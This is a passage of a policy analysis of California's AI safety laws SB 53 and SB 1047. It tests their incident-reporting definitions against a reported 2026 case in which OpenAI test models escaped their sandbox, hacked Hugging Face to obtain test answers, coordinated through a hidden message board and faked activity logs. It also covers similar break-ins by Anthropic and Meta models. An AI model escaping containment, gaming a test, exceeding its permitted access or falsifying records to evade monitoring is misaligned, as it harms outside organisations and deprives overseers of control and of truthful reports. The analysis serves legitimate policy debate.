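Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same system. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. The law also lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting scheme as a substitute if it is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses the federal scheme and doesn't follow it violates California law.

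The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot request them. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and governor a yearly report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents it has reviewed.

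There are good reasons to keep incident reports confidential. A detailed report could help an attacker exploit the same weakness, and companies will probably write more frankly if their competitors can't read it. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so if two incidents qualify in a year, Cal OES can say little about them without revealing which companies were involved.

### How the definitions narrowed

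Developers have to report only four kinds of incident. The table compares their definitions in the July 2025 bill and in the final text that September, using two staff analyses from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| Kind of incident | July 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, changes to or theft of model weights | Any unauthorised case | Only if it results in death or injury |
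| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Only if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Any case outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | Only if it also demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

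The lower casualty figure broadened the law slightly, but the other changes narrowed it more. Under the July version, the theft of a frontier model's weights would have triggered a report at once, but under the final text the developer need not report the theft until somebody has been hurt.

This also weakened the 24-hour rule, which the committee had added in July. The rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, and of the four kinds of incident in the final text, only deception can qualify before harm occurs. If a terrorist group steals a model's weights and the developer learns that an attack is days away, SB 53's 24-hour deadline does not apply because nobody has been hurt yet. It would have applied under the July definition.

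The committee's staff listed the change among those made "to address opposition concerns" and described it as limiting some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", but did not identify who had asked for it. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Newsom's staff may therefore have wanted the injury requirement, or merely accepted it. His veto message did not call for it, and the requirement reduces the evidence the law produces.

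Wiener's description of the bill did not reflect the change. In a press release on the California State Senate website, his office listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents companies would have to report to Cal OES. Anyone relying on that summary would have expected the state to receive a report in July 2026.

### What OpenAI disclosed

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models and datasets, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable research prototype.

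OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The models escaped the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI found no sign of a wider aim and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

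*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California State Assembly's background paper for an August hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The models also got into accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI's staff made contact.

In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report with more details. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents (copies of the models working on their own) had found a hidden message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had limited the investigators to an 18-day period, and they had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked.

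### Four definitions, one hack

The definition about model weights is the easiest to rule out. The final text requires both that someone stole or altered a model's weights and that someone died or was injured. OpenAI did not report any theft or alteration of its models' weights, and nobody died or was injured.

The hack meets part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The law counts only certain kinds of conduct as sources of that risk, including a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's models did both, but not at the scale the definition requires. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair the damage, but no one has suggested that this cost anything near $1 billion.

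OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, too. An ordinary reader would probably call this a loss-of-control incident, but since September 2025 the definition has required death or bodily injury, so a break-in that harms only a company and its data does not qualify, regardless of how many agents take part.

The definition of deception is harder to dismiss because it does not require any harm. Escaping from a test environment is not deceptive in itself, but an agent that fakes activity logs seems to be using deception to subvert the developer's monitoring, which relies on those logs.

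OpenAI could reply that all this happened during an evaluation, but the law's exception for evaluations covers only deception, and only in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not to find out whether the models would mislead OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exception when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. KQED also mentions an earlier case in which a researcher challenged a version of Anthropic's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system. If Mythos had used deception to do so, Anthropic would have had a better claim to the exception, at least until the model went further than the researcher had asked.

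The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and reasonable people could disagree about whether the hack met it. OpenAI called the hack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote that its models' theoretical abilities had been shown to apply in the real world. Hundreds of agents that coordinate an attack and falsify their records look more dangerous than a chatbot that lies about finishing a task. But the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and a court might want to see how that could lead to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't define how large an increase is "material" or what to compare it with.

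OpenAI could also have argued that the models were not frontier models. The duty to report covers only models above the compute threshold, and outsiders can't check whether these models exceeded it. So the argument that deception made a report mandatory was respectable but not conclusive.

### "Did not meet the threshold"

At the 10 August hearing of the Assembly's privacy and cybersecurity committees, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. An agency spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to force companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

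Snow was right about death, injury and billion-dollar damage. His answer on deception came too early to be conclusive, because METR and Redwood published their findings about the faked logs later that month. The 15-day limit starts when a company discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that only learns afterwards that its models deceived it may still have to report.

That question would have been easy to overlook because two summaries of the reporting requirement left out deception, the one kind of incident that a developer must report even if nobody has been harmed. The Assembly's background paper for members said that companies must report incidents resulting in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and KQED gave much the same summary.

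The spokesperson has a point. AI companies presumably fall victim to phishing and stolen passwords like any other business, and Cal OES would learn little about AI from a report of each case. But in this incident the company's own models carried out the attack, which is much closer to the emergence of "advanced capabilities" that the legislature had given as its reason for collecting reports. A law could require companies to report attacks by their models without requiring them to report every phishing email or stolen password.

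Newsom also responded on the day of the hearing by announcing an AI cyber defence programme. It is based at the state's cybersecurity centre, part of Cal OES, and is meant to help defend public agencies and infrastructure. Witnesses from OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it, according to the transcript published by CalMatters (2026). The programme may make the next attack less damaging, but it doesn't give the state new information about what is happening inside AI companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later listed an *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025* for 27 October.

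### Would the July 2025 wording have caught it?

The July bill would probably have required a report, because its definition of lost control included damage to "rights in money or property" and set no minimum amount. Intruders had entered Hugging Face's private systems, and the company had to contain the attack and reconstruct what happened. OpenAI could have argued that the cost of this work was not "damage" to a property right, but that would have been hard to defend in public.

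The faked logs would have provided a second reason. The July bill's definition of deception had no catastrophic-risk test, so OpenAI could have relied only on the exception for evaluations. The size of each model would not have mattered either, because the bill covered all of a large developer's foundation models.

However, a report on the Hugging Face attack might have told the state almost nothing new. If OpenAI had learned of its role on 16 July, the day of Hugging Face's announcement, it would have had until 31 July to report. OpenAI published its own account ten days before that deadline. According to KQED, a spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

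A reporting duty is more useful for incidents that a company doesn't publicise. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and Reuters later connected it to an incident that month in which agents hijacked a German website. Hijacking a website fairly clearly damages someone's property. If OpenAI understood at the time what its agents had done, the July wording would have required it to tell the state within 15 days, perhaps a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials might still not have acted on the warning.

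### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs. Its witness at the August hearing, Kyla Guru, said the company had found three cases in which someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake. Its models, acting as if they were still in an exercise, got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic halted the testing, notified the organisations and asked an outside group to investigate. Guru said no customer data was affected.

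Three cases in 141,000 logs is about one in 47,000, a low rate but hardly reassuring for companies that run tests on this scale. Meta has also disclosed that its AI gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not require companies to report any of these incidents. In Anthropic's case, the models apparently treated the situation as still part of an exercise, so deception is an unlikely ground for reporting, and nobody was injured.

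Anthropic's review also exposed a limit that wider definitions would not remove. SB 53's deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, and the reporting section doesn't require anyone to search old logs. Anthropic discovered the break-ins because it chose to look for them. A company that monitors its models poorly will therefore have less to report than a careful one, and a yearly count of incidents could make the less careful company look safer.

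### The Attorney General's investigation

The state learned more by investigating. The California Attorney General's Office says it announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, although Duball puts the start in September in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November.

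In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also alleges similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own internal systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

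In July, KQED had written that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to mention it. The figure of 80 incidents partly answers that question for one company. Many of them may have been minor, and the word "control" is broad. But a count like this, broken down by severity and repeated each year, would come close to the empirical record Newsom had wanted in 2024. California got the count from an investigation that followed a public scandal rather than from the reporting system it had created for the purpose.

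Even then, Bonta did not get everything he asked for. He says OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation by refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about and by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A broader reporting duty would have strengthened his position, because SB 53 lets him seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each incident it unlawfully fails to report.

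Besides public nuisance, the complaint relies on California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta seeks much smaller penalties under that law, at $2,500 per violation from each defendant. He also wants a court order against the practices and repayment of money that people and organisations lost. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000 in penalties. It might instead count every customer who read a misleading statement, and the total could then be far larger.

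OpenAI says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It points out that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and says it has set up a framework for finding and disclosing further incidents. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta partly support its complaint about being singled out. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still decide which incidents to make public.

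## Would SB 1047 have done more, and are the dropped duties coming back?

In September 2026, several supporters of a stronger law said that events had proved them right. Wiener told Mission Local that opponents had dismissed the risks as science fiction, and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, called the veto a mistake because in national security a government should plan before an attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that with SB 1047 in force, California could have begun setting up mandatory audits, and companies would have had to do more to prevent losing control of their models.

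A former OpenAI employee told the same site that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by two years. That estimate is about right, though the delay differs by duty. A bill signed in September 2024 would normally have taken effect in January 2025, a year before SB 53, so California got published safety plans about a year later than it would have under SB 1047. The state has now gone nearly two years without the shutdown duty and nearly one year without the audits, which would have started in January 2026.

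Wiener also believed that SB 1047 would have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He was campaigning for Congress on AI safety at the time, so he had an interest in saying so, but his claim can be checked against the bill.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the hack?

Under the text the California Legislature passed in 2024, a safety incident had to demonstrably raise the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways. Two of them fit the hack well. OpenAI's models acted on their own in a way no user had requested, since OpenAI had asked them to solve a test, not to attack another company. The isolated environment meant to contain them also failed, which looks like a critical failure of controls. The definition didn't require a death or injury, and it made no exception for tests.

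The harder part is the risk of critical harm, which for a cyberattack meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that, but the bill required only that the risk had risen. Bonta could have pointed to the hundreds of agents that coordinated an attack and to the faked activity logs. OpenAI could have replied that the hack revealed a danger without increasing it, because the models were just as capable the day before. I doubt that would have persuaded a court, since agents loose on the internet are more dangerous than the same agents in a sealed test.

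SB 53 has a similar test for models that deceive their developers, so if SB 1047 obviously covered the hack, SB 53 arguably did too. The advantage of SB 1047 is that the state would not have had to prove deception first.

Both laws also depend on the same compute threshold. SB 1047 would have let the state change it, but *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, the digest on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, gives January 2027 as the deadline for the first regulations, which a state board would have had to approve. The original threshold of 10^26 operations would probably still have applied in July 2026, along with the $100 million cost test that SB 53 dropped. OpenAI has not shown that its models exceeded either. It is even more doubtful that the models in Anthropic's break-ins did, because at least one of them was not a frontier model.

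So Wiener is probably right about Hugging Face, provided at least one of the attacking models was large and expensive enough.

A report within 72 hours might not have achieved much. If OpenAI learned of its role on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the intrusion, the report would have been due by 19 July, two days before OpenAI told the public. The bill would have made a bigger difference in May, when OpenAI first noticed irregular activity, but only if the company had recognised that activity as a safety incident. It is unclear how much OpenAI understood at the time.

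### What the bill might have prevented

A law can cover an incident without preventing it, and the case that SB 1047 would have stopped the hack is much weaker.

The shutdown duty is the provision people now mention most, but there is no sign that OpenAI was unable to shut down its own models. OpenAI didn't know what they were doing, and Hugging Face had to stop the attack itself. Even a reliable way to shut the models down would not have helped without better monitoring.

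SB 1047 would also have required tests much like the one that went wrong. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could enable a critical harm, including a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. That requires measuring how well the model can hack, and a developer that leaves the usual safeguards on will underestimate this ability. The accident happened in the laboratory, but the bill was written mainly with release in mind. Its ban on unreasonably risky models would not have applied while a developer was only training or evaluating them.

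Audits had a better chance of helping. An auditor checking whether OpenAI followed its safety protocol might have asked how it isolated models during hacking tests. METR and Redwood, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked. An auditor with a legal duty to assess compliance could hardly have accepted that condition. But the first yearly audits were due during 2026, so OpenAI's might not have been finished by July, and the state's rules for auditors would not have been ready.

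The duty of reasonable care might have mattered most, because it could have changed OpenAI's behaviour before anything was reported. Calvin said the company had red flags in the spring and early summer and "continued business as usual". A lawyer who knew that the Attorney General could sue over carelessness might have advised stopping the tests in May. But the duty covered unreasonable risks of critical harm, and in May that lawyer could have thought half a billion dollars in damage very unlikely.

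The bill would more clearly have helped the state after the attack. Attorney General Bonta could have obtained OpenAI's unredacted protocol and test records on request, and might also have had an audit report. Instead, he spent the autumn issuing subpoenas and complaining that the answers were mostly public material. Whether this access would have prevented the next break-in depends on what he would have done with the documents.

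It is also hard to know what would have happened if Newsom had signed the bill. Companies might have challenged it in court, Congress might have tried harder to override it, and OpenAI might have run its tests somewhere else. Calvin said only that California "could have started" on audits, which is easier to defend than a claim that the hack would not have happened.

### Replies from Newsom's office and Congress

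Newsom's office disputed that the veto had left a gap. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that its inquiry ignored SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. She said SB 53 was designed to be updated.

SB 53's yearly review is a poor answer to the hack, because the definitions it must revisit concern which models and developers the law covers, not which incidents they must report. Later that month, Newsom decided that the law needed changing and didn't wait for the review.

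Most of the eight members of Congress who had asked for the veto declined to comment or did not respond. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna still thought that "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level" and called for an AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blamed for the incident.

That is consistent with the preference for federal law some of them expressed in 2024, and a national law would have advantages over fifty state laws. But the United States still has no comprehensive AI law, so in practice the choice in 2024 was between SB 1047 and nothing. Khanna's proposal is also hard to reconcile with another complaint about SB 1047, that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Reinforcement learning is part of development, so if it caused the incident, the place to intervene was inside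 the company, before anyone outside had used the model.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it. On 21 August 2026, it became the first major AI company to ask California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

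OpenAI proposed defining those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI's own attack on Hugging Face would easily have qualified, with no need to argue about billion-dollar damage. Its agents' hijacking of a German website in May might not have qualified unless the agents could also have reached confidential data. An agent's sabotage of OpenAI's own systems would not qualify, because OpenAI is not a third party.

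The proposal would still have fixed a defect. A duty to monitor is particularly useful because SB 53 requires companies to report only what they happen to discover.

Calvin found OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved at the time, but he welcomed the request. He wrote that many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release, and that it helps to hear this from OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at the company, was less patient and pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

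The Next Web credits Business Insider's Pranav Dixit with a more cynical reading, in which OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing their development. OpenAI had indeed paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Both readings can be true, and we can't judge from either whether the amendment was a good idea.

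The request came ten days before the legislature finished for the year. In mid-September Newsom was still asking his agencies how to widen the definition of an incident, so lawmakers don't seem to have acted on the request.

### What Newsom signed in September

The legislature sent Newsom dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day of its session. The closest to the dropped audit requirement was SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney. It lets the state recognise independent verification organisations, which have the expertise to assess the safety of AI systems. McNerney's press release on the State Senate website says the framework is voluntary and carries out one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert group. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an auditor every year, while SB 813 helps developers who want an assessment find a credible assessor.

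In *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale groups SB 813 with AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors, and notes that Connecticut and Virginia already had laws of this kind.

Newsom was less hesitant about audits for a particular use of AI. On 10 September he signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, programs that people talk to like a friend. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue. On 30 September he signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

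Newsom therefore accepted audits and private lawsuits in 2026 when they applied to chatbots for children. This fits the preference in his veto message for rules based on where a system is used and what it decides. It also makes it harder to believe that he opposed audits or liability on principle. He had not yet accepted mandatory audits of companies simply because they develop frontier models.

### The order of 18 September

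Newsom moved closer to that on 18 September. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom had revived parts of the bill he vetoed, including a "kill switch" for emergencies. The Fox Business headline went further: *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (Cirrone, 2026).

The order contains no such mandate. The text of *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) tells the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and outside experts, and to submit recommendations by 16 November. The agency had to address the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of four changes to state law:

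- placing independent verification organisations on site at every large frontier developer
- having such organisations verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must produce
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, which a verification organisation would keep testing
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of losses of control

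CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* correctly says that the order does not require a shutoff yet. The order bound only the state itself, giving the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations under the new law.

Even so, it was a large change of position. Three of the four items correspond to duties in SB 1047 that had disappeared or shrunk by the time Newsom signed SB 53. His reasons had changed too. In 2024 he wanted an empirical analysis before legislating, but in the order he cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He also noted that company leaders were now asking for stricter rules.

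Newsom also had political reasons for the order. Kuang describes him as a likely presidential candidate in 2028 and says the order came amid public alarm over the break-outs and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. Supporters of SB 1047 had suspected in 2024 that his ambitions counted against the bill, but by September 2026 those ambitions may have given him a reason to support its contents.

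Newsom again appointed experts, four this time: Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI and regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Nelson said the question was "not whether to govern AI, but how". The four had less than eight weeks, compared with the nine months the 2024 experts had to write their report.

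### Did Newsom contradict his veto message?

Months before the break-outs, R Street (2026), a think tank that had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, accused him of abandoning his veto message by implementing "the exact framework he decried in 2024". It was objecting to his executive order of 30 March on state purchasing. R Street argued that the order required AI vendors to make promises about loose terms such as "harmful bias" without defining them, and treated a tool that summarises meeting notes like one that predicts crime.

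This argument has some merit. The state can learn little about the risks of a particular use from a company's statement about its general policies, and in 2024 Newsom had insisted on looking at particular uses. R Street was also right that SB 1047 had gone through hearings and votes, while Newsom issued the purchasing order alone.

But "exact framework" is an exaggeration. SB 1047 would have applied to every developer of a large enough model, enforced by fines and lawsuits. The purchasing order applies to companies that want to sell to the state, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. The order also left the terms for later, so R Street was criticising standards that nobody had written yet. Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* says that officials were to develop a plan for vetting companies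 based partly on how they explain their policies.

The September order is a better example for R Street's argument. It raises the possibility of placing inspectors inside every large frontier developer and requiring a kill switch for every frontier model, regardless of how the model is used. Newsom could defend the change by saying that the evidence now exists. That would answer his old objection about evidence, but not his objection to applying strict standards to basic functions.

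### The November recommendations

The agency's 85-page report came out on 18 November. Its proposals go further than SB 1047 in several respects, as the table shows.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Question in the September order | November recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Disclose any use of outside evaluators | Verifiers on site | Mandatory verifiers on site |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No mention | Kill switch, tested regularly | State may order it in an emergency |
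| Safety standards | Developer's own, plus reasonable care | Developer's own | Standards that a verifier finds adequate | Minimum standards set by the state |
| Incident reports | Any listed event that raises the risk of critical harm | Mostly events that cause death or injury | Add losses of control | Wider reporting |

The shutdown proposal is the clearest case. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models, but left the decision mostly to them unless a court intervened. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the new proposal would let state officials order an immediate shutdown of a system they consider dangerous. That is a much larger power, and using it well would require officials who can quickly judge how dangerous a model is.

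*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents all this as the next step for SB 53. The report also proposes limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. SB 1047 did not address this subject.

Newsom's office collected only favourable reactions the next day, but they are still useful because some came from people who had pushed for stronger laws and knew the details. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, praised the mandatory evaluators and the state's power to set minimum standards and require corrective action. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had expected the kill switch section to be "kind of silly" and was pleasantly surprised. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, welcomed a proposal to treat a company as a large frontier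 developer if it spends heavily on AI research, regardless of its revenue.

That last change would close one of the gaps in SB 53. Alder, the hypothetical startup with a $200 million model and little revenue, would then probably face the full duties.

Bullock also noticed that the report leaves questions to the legislature, including who chooses the verifiers and who pays them. A verifier that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient, and the same worry applied to the auditors in SB 1047. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the evaluators' job and its pitfalls.

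None of this is law. Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report, and that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for them. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) points to proposals from McNerney on safety standards and mandatory evaluations and from Senator Josh Becker on the pace of AI development. Newsom would have liked a special session so that the laws could take effect sooner, but the decision will more likely fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra.

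Becerra has promised to move quickly on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Three of those four resemble duties that Wiener had to give up or narrow. Becerra's list omits liability and, like the four questions in Newsom's order, a duty of reasonable care. Wiener's judgment about what "didn't fly" in 2024 may still hold in Sacramento.

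It no longer holds everywhere. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which has passed. One would require approval before an advanced model is released, and another would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

### What California can do without a new law

Some improvements don't need the legislature. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report on carrying out SB 53, appeared eight days before the state's recommendations. Scott Singer led the writing, and his co-authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, from Newsom's first expert group, and Michael Chen, who has since joined Cal OES.

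They argue that choices made early in the law's life will shape how California manages AI risks for years. These choices include which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be, and how officials should triage information about incidents.

The last of these is the most practical. Cal OES could explain when it thinks deception by a model shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", the vague condition that the Hugging Face case depended on. It could also invite companies to report break-ins that the law doesn't require them to report, and decide which reports need an expert's attention the same day. The Attorney General could bring a case over an empty framework to find out how much detail the courts require. The Department of Technology could recommend a lower compute threshold in January.

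But guidance cannot remove the words "death" and "injury" from a statute, and inviting companies to report works least well with those that most need watching. Singer and colleagues accept this, writing that California will also need a stronger system of evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. They call SB 53 "a critical first step".

### First step or delay?

That phrase assumes that disclosure leads on to something stronger. So far the evidence is mixed.

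One point in SB 53's favour is that the people now trying to strengthen California's rules are mostly trying to amend it. OpenAI asked for an amendment. Newsom's September order uses SB 53's category of large frontier developer, calls for verification of the documents the law requires and proposes to widen its definition of an incident. Because SB 53 existed, legislators could also summon an official in August and hear him say that the hack had not met the law's threshold, which gave them a specific gap to repair.

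SB 53 did much less to supply the evidence that changed people's minds, though supplying such evidence was supposed to be the point of a disclosure law. The public learned about the break-outs from Hugging Face, the AI companies' voluntary statements, journalists, and investigators whom OpenAI had let in. The law's defenders can fairly answer that it was only months old and that Cal OES has not yet published its first annual summary of incidents. But a summary published in January 2027 would come too late to inform the arguments of 2026.

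The case that disclosure laws delayed stronger rules is strongest in New York, where SB 53 gave Hochul ready-made language to replace a bill that included a release ban. In California, Newsom's office was still using SB 53 in September 2026 to deflect questions about the veto, but he ordered work on stronger rules that same month.

I think the veto, not SB 53, caused the delay in California. As far as anyone can tell, Wiener gave up no realistic chance of winning audits or a shutdown duty in 2025 by accepting disclosure, except perhaps the audits due to start in 2030. SB 53 would be to blame only if Newsom would otherwise have signed something stronger before the summer of 2026, and nothing he did before then suggests that.
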